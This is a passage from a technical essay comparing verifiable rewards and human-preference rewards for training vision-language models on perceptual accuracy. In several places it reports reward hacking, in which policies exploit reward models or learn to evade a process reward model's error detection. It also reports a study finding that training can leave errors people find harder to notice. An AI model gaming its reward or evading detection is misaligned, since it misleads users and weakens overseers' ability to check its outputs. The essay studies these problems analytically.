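The rule helped most with counting, where GRPO beat imitation by 16 to 20 points. The two methods were within about a point of each other at finding a described object and at reading. Yu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when a picture has many objects, because there are more ways to do the task.

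The order of points can't explain much of why imitation does worse, even though imitation requires a particular order when any would do. When the researchers replaced free matching with a fixed order, counting accuracy fell by no more than a point, though the object detection score dropped from 31.9 to 23.5.

They also found that reasoning in words before answering lowered counting accuracy on the validation images from 78.1% to 74.9%, and accuracy on RefCOCO+ from 81.7% to 67.9%. ViCrit's models do reason before answering, which may suit a task that requires checking a long text one claim at a time.

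Yu and colleagues tested the model trained on counting on eight broad benchmarks. Its scores changed little on most of them, but rose by 3.3 points on MM-Vet and 11.7 on LLaVA-Bench. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model that counts better also writes the right number when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

Many groups have since used similar rewards. In *From Structure to Synergy*, a survey of visual perception in these models, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) list work on counting, segmentation (tracing an object's outline), defect detection and video, among other tasks. They note that most of this work is still limited to fixed types of task.

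Geometry could also be combined with ViCrit's task. If a policy had to draw a box around the part of the image that contradicts the caption, as well as name the wrong words, it couldn't rely on the caption alone and would at least have to find the bicycles. This is still difficult for models. When *GAVEL* (2026) tested them on locating caption errors in the image, Qwen3-VL-30B's box reached an overlap of 0.5 with the correct one in only 22.8% of cases. GPT-5 did better than Qwen3-VL-30B only under a looser standard.

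### What a rule catches that a comparison misses

If a question has a recorded correct answer, the rule catches every wrong answer to it, whereas the labellers in the bicycle example noticed only one wrong count in five. There is also no reward model, so the policy can't exploit one that scores responses without using the image. Somebody still had to notice the detail once, when counting the bicycles or writing the caption, but that person was describing the picture rather than choosing between two texts.

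The reward depends only on the answer being checked. If the altered phrase in a ViCrit caption is about a dog, the policy's ability to count the bicycles in the image doesn't affect its reward. By contrast, a labeller comparing two descriptions might notice any mistake in either, including one that is not in an answer key.

ViCrit and Perception-R1 both reward a model for getting a detail right when the task is about that detail, but neither scores descriptions the model writes. Any improvement in its descriptions therefore has to carry over from these tasks. ViCrit shows that this happens to some extent for invented objects. Neither project measured wrong counts, colours or positions in its models' descriptions.

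It is also unclear how the two signals would compare under equal conditions. Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both compared their rewards with imitation, but neither trained a model on preferences. Long and colleagues came closer by training the same base model with ordinary DPO and with their object-list reward, but this changed the algorithm as well as the signal. A study that holds the images, budget and algorithm fixed is hard to find, although one may exist.

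Such a study would have to account for the cost of labels. For *DetailVerifyBench*, a professional annotation company charged 12 yuan to check a long caption that had no errors and 17 yuan to correct one that did, or roughly $2 per caption. Sun, Shen and colleagues paid about 30 cents for each comparison when they trained LLaVA-RLHF. One checked caption therefore costs as much as six to eight comparisons, but it can supply several questions whose answers a program can check.

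## What checkable rewards still miss

If the correct answer is three bicycles, a rule that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to every response that ends in "three". The model may have counted the bicycles, or it may have guessed because small groups of bicycles are common. It may also have gotten the dog's color wrong earlier in the response. Training on such rewards raises benchmark scores, but the scores alone don't show whether the model has become better at using images.

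### Training on grey canvases

One way to find out is to take the images out of training, as Li and colleagues did with reward models. *Same Reward, Different Skills* does this with policies. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 1,288 questions from Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and rewarded only right answers. One version trained with the real diagrams. The others trained on the same questions with a uniform grey canvas, no image, or a caption that a model wrote without seeing the question. All of them then took the same 601-question test with real diagrams. The untrained model got 17.5% right.

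| Training input | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of the real-image gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 | 100% |
| Captions | 17.1 | 72% |
| No images | 13.7 | 57% |
| Grey canvases | 12.5 | 52% |

Training the 7-billion-parameter version on grey canvases recovered 78% of the gain from training on real images (95% interval: 64% to 92%). That figure comes from one run per condition.

Training on grey canvases helped partly because the model learned to state its answers in a form that the marking program could read, but that isn't the main explanation. On the 497 questions where the program could already read the untrained model's answer, this training still recovered 51% of the gain. The model may have become better at geometric reasoning, then applied it to diagrams that it could already read.

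The trained models did need the images during the test. Without them, no version gained more than five points. A developer who removes the images only at test time would therefore see that the model uses them, but might wrongly conclude that it learned to do so from the training images. Training ViCrit on grey canvases would help show how much of its improvement came from images.

### The same question about two pictures

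The researchers also tested particular visual skills separately. Their main test has 600 pairs of coordinate plots with labelled points. The question names a point and asks for one of its coordinates. The two plots in a pair differ in one fact that changes the answer, and the question stays the same. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both plots:

$$\mathrm{PairAcc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

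Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the answer for the first plot of pair $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $C_{j,b}$ is the same for the second plot.

Suppose the question asks for the x-coordinate of point K8, which is −1 in the first plot and 6 in the second. A model that ignores the image and always outputs its most likely answer, instead of sampling, gives the same answer both times because the question is the same. That answer can be right for at most one of the plots. The same is true of every pair, so every product has at least one factor of zero and the whole score is zero. Under ordinary marking, the same model could get up to half the questions right by luck.

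A model can't get a high score without using the images, but a low score doesn't show that it ignores them, because a model can also fail a pair by misreading one plot. Khanbayov and Kurban made a similar point about judges and edited pictures.

The untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved 45.5% of these pairs. Geometry3K training with real images raised this by only 1.8 points, which was not a meaningful change under the study's equivalence test, and training with grey canvases lowered it by 2.8. The models did not get better at finding the right point, but they did get better at the last step of the task, reading the value of a point already marked on the plot. Scores on this step rose by 14.3 points after training with real images and 13.8 after training with grey canvases.

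### Longer training

In two more runs, the researchers trained the small model for 400 steps, always with real images, and updated the image encoder as well.

| Training steps | Geometry3K, run 1 | Geometry3K, run 2 | Named points, run 1 | Named points, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% | 49.6% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
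| 400 | 43.6% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 41.3% |

By the end, benchmark accuracy was about two and a half times its starting level, but the model was worse at locating named points. The losses are modest, at 4.8 and 4.2 points, and the second is only just distinguishable from zero. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best benchmark score would have stopped at step 200, before most of the loss. These runs also differed from the shorter ones in several ways, including the trainable encoder and the unfiltered questions, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the loss. Such a loss isn't inevitable, since 100 steps of ordinary training with real images improved the larger model's score on the same pairs by 3.5 points.

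The new mistakes were largely consistent across models. The three small models trained on grey canvases each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and 39 of those pairs were the same in all three. When all three answered the same plot wrongly, their answer was nearly always the same, most often 1 where the correct answer was −1. Models trained with real images made many of the same mistakes, so the training images can't have caused them. A missing minus sign is a small visual error that is easy to overlook in a fluent response.

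### Questions that can't be answered without looking

*Same Reward, Different Skills* proposes two conditions for training questions. A model should need the image to earn the reward, and it should get the question right on some attempts and wrong on others, so that its answers earn different rewards.

The researchers met both conditions with questions that describe the target only by a relation, such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" To answer, the model has to find the lowest point and read its x-coordinate. Half of the 2,880 training prompts asked for a coordinate like this, and the other half asked for the point's label. The plots had 8 or 12 points and again came in pairs. Without the images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model gave the right answer only 0.3% of the time.

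They trained this model with ordinary GRPO, giving half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right format. They then tested it on new plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training, and scored each question separately rather than in pairs.

| Training | Steps | Accuracy at finding and reading the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.5% |
| Grey canvases | 30 | 38.5% |
| Real images with captions (average of three runs) | 30 | 54.5% |
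| Real images | 30 | 74.0% |
| Real images | 100 | 87.5% |

Training on grey canvases gave none of the gain this time. It ran for only 30 steps, so the fair comparison is with 74.0%, not 87.5%. Across four repetitions, training on real images scored 33.5 to 38 points higher.

That comparison is a little easier to win than it looks, because a model given only grey canvases almost never gets these questions right. It therefore earned hardly any reward for correctness and had little to learn from.

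The models trained with captions make a better comparison because they had the real images and earned plenty of reward. The researchers added a caption of each plot to the prompt, which alone let the untrained model answer about half of the training questions that asked for a coordinate. By step 30, the models trained with captions were earning as much reward for correct answers as the models trained without them. But when tested on images alone, they had gained 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the same runs without captions. The images, questions and reward were identical, so the extra text must have eliminated nearly two thirds of the improvement.

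The skill also carried over to the test with named points, where the share of solved pairs rose from 76.8% to 94.8%. As in Long and colleagues' training, the image encoder stayed fixed, so the gain came from the language model. But scores on reading marked values in differently drawn plots and in tables changed by at most 5.3 points, and the table scores were already near the maximum.

Training only on these plots lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the plots made up one third of the training mixture, accuracy was 51.9%, and the model still achieved more than 80% of the gain at finding targets. Each mixture had only one run.

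The researchers trained only Qwen2.5-VL models, although they tested two other model families without training them. All of this training used synthetic coordinate plots, in which a program sets the position of every point and can change one fact exactly. Photographs can't be controlled this way. To pair a photograph of three bicycles with one of four, somebody would have to find or make a matching photograph and check that nothing else in the picture or the question reveals the number.

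### Finding the claim that was wrong

Even when a question requires the image, the reward for the final answer doesn't identify mistakes along the way. A policy might write:

> A black dog lies to the left of the bicycles. One bicycle is by the door and two more lean beside it, so there are three.

The answer is right, so GRPO makes every token in the response more likely, including "black".

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, built a process reward model for visual claims and called it Perceval. It receives the image, the question and the response, compares each claim with the image, and returns a list of the exact phrases that it considers wrong. A program finds these phrases in the response and lowers the advantage of their tokens:

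$$\hat A'_{i,t}=\hat A_i-\alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|\hat A_i|$$

$\hat A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage of response $i$. The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ is in a marked phrase and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. At $\alpha=0.5$ the results are:

| Advantage of the whole response | Unmarked tokens | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 |
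| −1 | −1 | −1 − 0.5 × 1 = −1.5 |

Under this formula, the words Perceval marks still have a positive advantage when the response has the right answer. Training therefore makes a false claim such as "black" more likely, though only half as strongly as the words around it. If every response in a group has the right answer, every advantage is zero, so the marks have no effect.

Min and colleagues used a much smaller penalty, $\alpha=0.1$, so the two values for marked tokens would be 0.9 and −1.1. They trained Qwen2.5-VL models with and without Perceval, and applied it only to training questions that depend mainly on perception. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

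| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects in large images) | 80.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics with pictures) | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |

Perceval scored higher than plain GRPO on seven of the eight benchmarks at each model size. The smaller model did slightly worse on BLINK, and the larger one on questions about charts. Most of the gains are small. V* has 191 questions, so the gains there are six questions for the smaller model and four for the larger.

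Too large a penalty can also hurt performance. At $\alpha=0.3$, the smaller model did worse than with plain GRPO on three of the four benchmarks the researchers checked. They suggest that the marked phrases contain many harmless words, which a large penalty also discourages. They compared values of $\alpha$ on benchmarks that also appear in the main results, which probably inflates those results slightly.

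### A learned judge again

Min and colleagues trained Perceval to find errors by imitating another model's labels. Qwen2.5-VL answered questions, mostly about locating small objects, and a stronger model, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, marked the errors in its answers. Perceval will tend to miss whatever the labelling model missed, so it has some of the weaknesses of a reward model trained on human choices.

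The rule for the final answer limits the harm from Perceval's mistakes. Perceval can change the size of an advantage but not its sign, so a policy can't get a positive advantage for a wrong answer by exploiting those mistakes.

The researchers also checked for reward hacking by tracking the share of the policy's responses that Perceval marked. The share fell at first and then levelled off, which they found reassuring because it should have kept falling if the policy was learning to evade Perceval's detection. But the same curve would appear if the policy had stopped improving, or had replaced some detectable errors with ones Perceval misses. A sample of responses checked by people would be better evidence.

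Just, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *More Than the Final Answer*, judge the model's description of the image instead of marking phrases. In their method, PeRL-VL, the policy first describes the image, then reasons, then answers. GPT-4o decides whether the description is faithful to the image and contains enough information to answer the question. In the strictest version, the reward is

$$r=0.1\,r_{\text{format}}+0.9\,r_{\text{answer}}\,r_{\text{description}}$$

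where each term on the right is 0 or 1. In the right format, a correct answer earns 1 if the description passes and only 0.1 if it fails. Calling the dog black could therefore cost the policy nearly the whole reward, which is a much stronger penalty than Perceval's. But the policy gets no information about which part of the description was wrong.

In their experiments, ordinary RLVR, which rewarded only final answers, improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mathematics but lowered its score on HallusionBench, a test for visual hallucination, from 43.8 to 37.7. Adding the description reward raised the score to 47.2, and training the model on text-only reasoning beforehand raised it further to 55.9.

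GPT-4o also checked the reasoning in responses from training. Among responses with the right final answer, it found faulty reasoning in 41% when training rewarded only the answer and 33% with the description reward. Because the same model supplied the reward, the policy may partly have learned what GPT-4o accepts. The policies trained on answers alone didn't have to write a description first. Long and colleagues found that writing one can improve answers by itself, so that step may account for some of the gain.

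A weaker judge helped much less. When the untrained Qwen model judged the descriptions in place of GPT-4o, the HallusionBench score was 40.2, higher than with answers alone but below the score before any training.

Training can adjust credit without a judge, at least for some errors. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that come with several images. Of about 33,000 such questions from public benchmarks, 24.2% could be answered from one image or from the question alone, and a policy that takes this shortcut earns the full reward. The paper's training method compares how likely each token is given all the images with how likely it is given only the most helpful one, and gives more credit to tokens that need more than one image. This raised three models' scores on questions that do require several images by 2.6 to 6.0 points, more than twice the gain from any other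 training objective tested. The comparison shows whether a word depends on more than one image, but not whether it is true, so it wouldn't correct a mistake about the dog's colour.

### Errors that people struggle to find

Training on known answers could also change which errors remain. If it mostly removes the mistakes people notice easily, the model becomes more accurate, but its remaining mistakes will be harder for people to catch.

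Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, tested this with a dataset of 2,728 questions about images. They recruited 65 volunteers to judge whether claims matched their images. Five people judged each claim, with a limit of 20 seconds. The researchers then sorted the false claims into two categories:

- **Obvious:** at least four of the five people judged the claim correctly. An example is calling a visibly cloudy sky "clear and cloudless".
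- **Elusive:** at most two of the five judged it correctly, or three did and the median time was over 12 seconds. An example is calling a boat "wooden" when its material is hard to make out.

The dataset has 1,114 questions based on obvious errors, 715 based on elusive ones, and 899 about content that the image supports. The last group discourages a model from rejecting everything.

Five people are too few to sort individual claims reliably. If people judge a claim correctly 60% of the time, there is about a one in three chance that at least four of the five get it right, and about the same chance that at most two do. Claims sorted into the wrong category should make the two categories look more alike than they are.

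The researchers trained three models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions where a group's answers are all right or all wrong. They also trained each model with their own version, DAPO-V, which gives more weight to questions that people found difficult. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Obvious: untrained | Obvious: DAPO | Obvious: DAPO-V | Elusive: untrained | Elusive: DAPO | Elusive: DAPO-V |
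|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 27.9 | 44.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 37.9 | 58.9 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 53.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 32.7 | 56.8 | 65.1 |

Plain DAPO reduced errors on both elusive and obvious questions, but in all three models it removed a larger share of the obvious errors. This was true even for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose accuracy rose by more points on elusive questions than on obvious ones. For LLaVA, training removed 58% of the errors on obvious questions and 36% of those on elusive ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, elusive questions would account for 59% of LLaVA's errors before training and 69% afterwards.

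The reward itself doesn't favour obvious errors, because the rule compares each response with a known correct answer and gives the same point for a match whether the error is obvious or elusive. The untrained models already did much worse on the elusive questions, so a simpler explanation is that details people struggle to make out are also hard for models.

### Whether people catch what remains

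Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the errors. They had LLaVA describe the same images before training, after DAPO and after DAPO-V, and picked out 100 false sentences from each version. Ten participants judged whether each sentence matched the image, without knowing which version it came from. They caught 70% of the false sentences from the untrained model, 60% after DAPO and 77.2% after DAPO-V. They took an average of 13.2 seconds over each sentence from DAPO, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model.

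This result fits the worry that the remaining errors become harder to notice. The study is also more relevant to the bicycles than the studies of labellers described earlier are, because it uses images. But it covers only one model, and with 100 sentences per version, some of the ten-point drop could be due to which sentences the researchers happened to pick.

It is also hard to tell from these figures how often participants noticed an error. If participants who noticed nothing wrong always said that the sentence matched, they noticed 60% of the errors after DAPO. If they guessed instead, they noticed only 20% and flagged another 40% by luck. These two rates lie on either side of the 40% threshold in the bicycle example. The participants also had an easier task than labellers do, since they checked one sentence at a time.

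DAPO-V works by changing the weight of each question. If a fraction $a$ of people judged the claim correctly, the question gets a difficulty of $w=1-a$. The advantage of a response is then

$$\hat A=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{p_H}\,w\Big)\big(C-\bar C\big)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar C$ is the group's average, and $p_H$ is the share of training questions with human judgements. The number $\lambda$ rises during training when the model makes too many errors on difficult questions and falls when it makes few. If $\lambda/p_H$ is 1, a question that only one person in five judged correctly counts 1.8 times as much as it would in training on correctness alone, while one that everybody judged correctly counts the same as before. The researchers don't divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, because that would cancel the extra weight.

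This improved accuracy on elusive questions by 5.8 to 9.7 points over plain DAPO, without lowering accuracy on obvious ones. The advantage was much smaller on other benchmarks, such as HallusionBench, where it was 0.3 to 1.7 points. The extra weight also falls on the questions whose reference answers are most likely to be wrong. Pang and colleagues reviewed these answers by hand, but if four out of five people misjudge the material of a boat, a reviewer could too. DAPO-V would then penalise the right answer more heavily than plain DAPO does.

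## How current training pipelines use both signals

Many developers now train one model on both preferences and checkable answers. Cho and colleagues note that recent vision-language models include a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often together with rewards from preference models. Preferences now supply a smaller share of the training signal than they did for InstructGPT, whose reward model scored every response in the reinforcement learning stage. Newer pipelines use preferences mostly for requests without a known correct answer.

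### How StepFun sorts its prompts

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail how the Chinese developer StepFun trained an open vision-language model with 10 billion parameters. After imitation training, the model went through 1,400 iterations of PPO. Of these, 600 used verifiable rewards, 300 used preference rewards, and 500 used verifiable rewards to teach the model to combine several of its own attempts at a problem. Going by the published batch sizes, the preference rewards covered about 1.2 million of some 6.7 million responses, or 18%.

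A prompt needs a known answer to enter the verifiable stage, and it also has to pass three filters:

- **Checkability:** GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, checks the prompt four times, and all four checks must agree.
- **Relevance of the image:** an early version of STEP3-VL-10B judges whether the image and the question both contribute something.
- **Difficulty:** out of 24 attempts at the question, some must be right and some wrong.

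The filters for relevance and difficulty resemble the two conditions proposed in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, although StepFun uses a model to judge whether the image matters instead of testing the question without the image. The checkability filter uses GPT-OSS-120B, which takes only text, so four matching verdicts suggest that an answer is easy to check, but not that the recorded answer is right.

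The reward then depends on the task. If the model has to draw a box around the dog or point at it, a formula measures the overlap or the distance, as in Perception-R1. For general visual questions, GPT-OSS-120B decides whether the response matches the recorded answer. This model's judgment isn't a fixed rule, but a rigid rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 mathematical answers on which a common rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and people agreed with o3 on 94% of them.

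StepFun also wants the verifier to penalise correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. A text-only verifier can catch a contradiction in the reasoning, but if the response calls a brown dog black before reaching the correct answer, "three", the text may not reveal the mistake.

Prompts without a definite answer go to the preference stage. They come from StepFun's own collections and from public ones, including VisionArena. One of StepFun's strongest models writes a response to each prompt, and a reward model reasons about how the policy's response compares with it before giving a score. StepFun calls this stage RLHF, but in describing the reward model it doesn't specify whether people labelled the comparisons used for training. The stage also applies penalties, including one that reduces the reward to zero for a made-up reference or link, an error that Anthropic's crowdworkers often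 let through.

StepFun sorts requests rather than the individual claims in responses. "How many bicycles are there?" would go to the verifiable stage. "Describe this photograph" has no single correct answer, so it would presumably go to the preference stage, even if the response says there are four bicycles. A checkable error can therefore be left to a reward model that judges overall quality.

That reward model compares the policy's response with one from a stronger model, which helps it detect some errors. If the policy wrote "four bicycles" and the stronger model wrote "three bicycles", the conflict is visible in the text, much as the captions made it visible in LLaVA-RLHF. But the comparison doesn't reveal the mistake if the stronger model also wrote "four".

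Even direct counting questions remain difficult for the finished model. STEP3-VL-10B scored 88.8% on CountBench, 70.9% on PixMo-Count and 33.7% on CountQA. It scored lower than GLM-4.6V-Flash, a 9-billion-parameter model, on all three, by margins ranging from slight to clear, but higher on most other visual tests.

### Other published pipelines

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three sources of reward that Alibaba's Qwen team used to train its Qwen3 language models on general tasks. Fixed rules checked properties such as format, a model scored some responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preference data scored responses without one.

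The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists only two sources of reward for its vision-language model, rules and models that compare a response with a reference. The first stage of reinforcement learning used about 30,000 prompts whose answers rules or code can check. The next stage covered general tasks, including image description, and aimed to match human preferences for helpfulness, accuracy and style. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3 scored the responses, comparing each with a ground-truth reference on several criteria, and the report mentions no new human comparisons for this stage.

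This arrangement is more promising than StepFun's for catching a wrong number of bicycles, if the reference gives the number. But the number is only one detail in the overall score, and the judges Park and colleagues tested often failed to penalise a false detail even when they could report the correct one.

The Qwen team also added tasks with verifiable rewards to correct particular small perceptual errors that earlier training had not removed. Imitation training had left the model with strong but wrong expectations, so the team gave it unusual counting problems and clocks that are hard to read. A counting problem of this kind might show a bicycle with three wheels, because a model could answer "two" from general knowledge.

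Z.ai, another Chinese developer, describes a broader mixture in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026). It trained the model on more than 30 kinds of task at once, combining scores from fixed rules and model judges. Compared with imitation training alone, reinforcement learning improved scores by 4.8% on locating described objects, 3.2% on pointing and 4.2% on reading text in images. In describing the rewards, Z.ai doesn't mention a reward model trained on human preferences or specify which tasks the judges scored without a reference. It also found that some abilities declined when no task in the mixture covered them, so a developer can't assume that a model will stay accurate on details outside the checked tasks.

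Accounts this detailed are hard to find for closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A full account would include which prompts go to which reward, how much each reward counts, who labelled the comparisons and whether anyone tested the reward model on small visual errors. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update confirms that user ratings were one of several rewards, but doesn't give their weight. Readers therefore can't tell from the published pipelines how much the most widely used chat models depend on human comparisons.

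### Whether gains carry over

None of these pipelines isolates the effect of the reward, because the prompts change along with it. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the two for text-only models. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, with the same PPO settings on 5,000 prompts each.

The prompts came from competition mathematics, questions on many subjects collected from the web ("Web"), or open-ended chat. For mathematics and Web prompts, the reward was either a check against the known answer or the score of a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was not given the answer. Chat prompts have no known answers, so only the reward model could score them. The table shows percentages. MATH500 tests mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns give win rates for open-ended responses, as judged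 by another model.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Known answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Known answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

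Training on chat with the reward model improved mathematics and programming about as much as training on mathematics with known answers. The model trained on known answers did slightly better on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%) and on MBPP, a second programming test (61.1% against 56.4%). Training on mathematics improved chat much less, producing 45% of the chat-trained model's improvement on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard.

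The gap in open-ended quality persisted when Yin and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, and when they replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also appeared with a larger Qwen model. But a reward model and a model judge may share preferences unrelated to accuracy, and neither test measures how many false statements a response contains.

I doubt these results mean that developers can largely do without known answers for tasks such as counting bicycles. A reward model can assess a mathematical argument from the text alone, but it needs the photograph to check a count, and reward models can get most preference pairs right without using the image. Training on 1,000 chat prompts had already produced most of the gain in mathematics, which suggests that it brought out abilities the model already had. Qwen3-4B-Base may have been good enough at mathematics for many kinds of reward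 to help.

The researchers also trained models first on mathematics with known answers and then on chat with the reward model, the same order as StepFun. This gave 83.2% on MATH500, the highest score of the smaller models, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. The reverse order gave 80.4% on MATH500 and 80.2% on Arena-Hard, so the order made little difference on these two tests.

### Turning a description into a checklist

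A rubric makes some of an open-ended response checkable. It lists conditions that a good response should meet, and a judge answers yes or no to each without having to decide which response is better overall. For the photograph, the conditions might be that the response should say there are three bicycles, the dog is brown, the dog is to the left of the bicycles and the sign reads BAKERY.

Wei and colleagues built PerceptionRubrics this way, as a benchmark rather than a training reward. It has 1,038 crowded or detailed images and 10,718 conditions, about ten per image. Roughly four of the ten are essential facts ("must-right"), and the other six are details that models tend to get wrong or leave out ("easy-wrong").

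If a description fails any essential condition, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the share of error-prone conditions that it meets:

$$S=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{j} m_i\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the description meets essential condition $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $e_i$ is the same for the error-prone conditions, and $j$ and $k$ are the numbers of essential and error-prone conditions. If the number of bicycles is essential and a description's only error is writing "four", this formula lowers the score from 1 to 0, while an ordinary average over ten conditions would lower it to 0.9.

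Models met most conditions individually but were much less likely to meet all the essential ones for an image. Wei and colleagues call this the reliability gap. Some gap is unavoidable, because a model that meets each of four conditions 90% of the time, with independent errors, meets all four only 66% of the time. The gap narrowed for stronger models, as expected, since at 97% per condition the figure for all four is 89%. A person reading a description wants every important fact to be right, so the rate of meeting all the essential conditions is more useful than the rate for individual ones.

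ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite had the best overall score, at 70.1%. Qwen3.5, the best open model, scored 61.6%, and STEP3-VL-10B scored 36.0%. Little is public about how the closed models were trained, so the difference can't be attributed to either kind of reward.

A rubric can discourage a model from giving less detail. "Several bicycles" would fail a condition that requires the exact number, whereas a reward that only penalises false claims would not penalise it. But a description could add a cat that isn't in the photograph without losing a point, unless the rubric includes a condition that rules it out.

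### Who writes and grades the conditions

PerceptionRubrics relied mostly on models for its construction and grading. GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Seed-1.8 each described an image, then ranked and rewrote one another's descriptions for up to two rounds. The researchers kept only images for which all three models settled on the same description, which people then lightly checked. Gemini-3-Pro turned each description into a list of conditions, drawing the error-prone ones from mistakes in other models' responses, and people refined the list. GPT-OSS-120B then graded each response.

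The grader receives text, so it checks whether a description agrees with the conditions. The models and people who wrote and checked the conditions determine whether they match the image. If all three models miscounted the bicycles in the same way, only the human check could catch the mistake, and the descriptions average 770 words. Discarding images the models disagree on probably removes many mistakes, but also some of the hardest images.

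The grading seems fairly stable. Wei and colleagues regraded three models with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and the ranking stayed the same, although GPT-OSS-120B's scores were about 6% lower.

Rubrics are already used as a training reward. *V-Rubrics* (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B on about 50,000 examples, each with its own rubric conditions, and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B assigned the rewards. With the all-or-nothing formula, a policy that meets all the essential conditions in only one response out of ten would have no success in 43% of groups of eight responses. Every response in such a group would score zero, so GRPO would learn nothing from it. Averaging over the conditions avoids this, but a wrong count once again lowers the reward only slightly.

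### How much to leave to preferences

The case for keeping preferences is that many qualities, such as politeness and creativity, have no single correct answer to check against, as Liu and colleagues point out. Yin and colleagues found support for this: training only on known answers led to much lower open-ended quality than using the reward model.

Aggarwal and colleagues instead trained a language model, using tasks with known answers, to reason before judging other models' responses. They then used its comparisons of several responses at a time as the reward for another model. This worked better than ordinary preference reward models or fixed rules, on mathematics and physics and on instruction-following tasks without an answer key. So learning to judge checkable answers can help with uncheckable ones too. They regard rubrics as a special case of this approach, because a judge that reasons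 can apply such criteria without a written list. Like Yin and colleagues, they worked only with text.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence from images that checked labels can be more useful than a better benchmark score for reducing this kind of error. The researchers built a reward model without human preference labels by training it to score web captions above altered copies. They then retrained it on the policy's own responses, which an automatic verifier had labelled. This reduced caption hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which measures invented objects, even though the retrained reward model scored lower on every reward benchmark.

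The two positions disagree more about whole training stages than about any single description. The number of bicycles can be checked without asking people for their preferences, but no answer key can settle whether a reader wants to hear about the quiet street. Even a rubric contains a preference, because somebody has to decide which facts are essential.

In the earlier example, the reward model scored the long description with four bicycles 0.44 points higher than the short, correct one. If a program also subtracts one point for a wrong count, the long description scores 0.56 points lower instead, and at $\beta=0.1$ optimisation divides the odds of producing it rather than the short one by about 270. A long description that correctly counts three bicycles still scores higher than both, so the policy can keep the detail that people like.

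Any penalty above 0.44 would make the short, correct description score higher than the long, wrong one, but a developer can't determine the right size from the data. When Yin and colleagues combined the two rewards, they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale.
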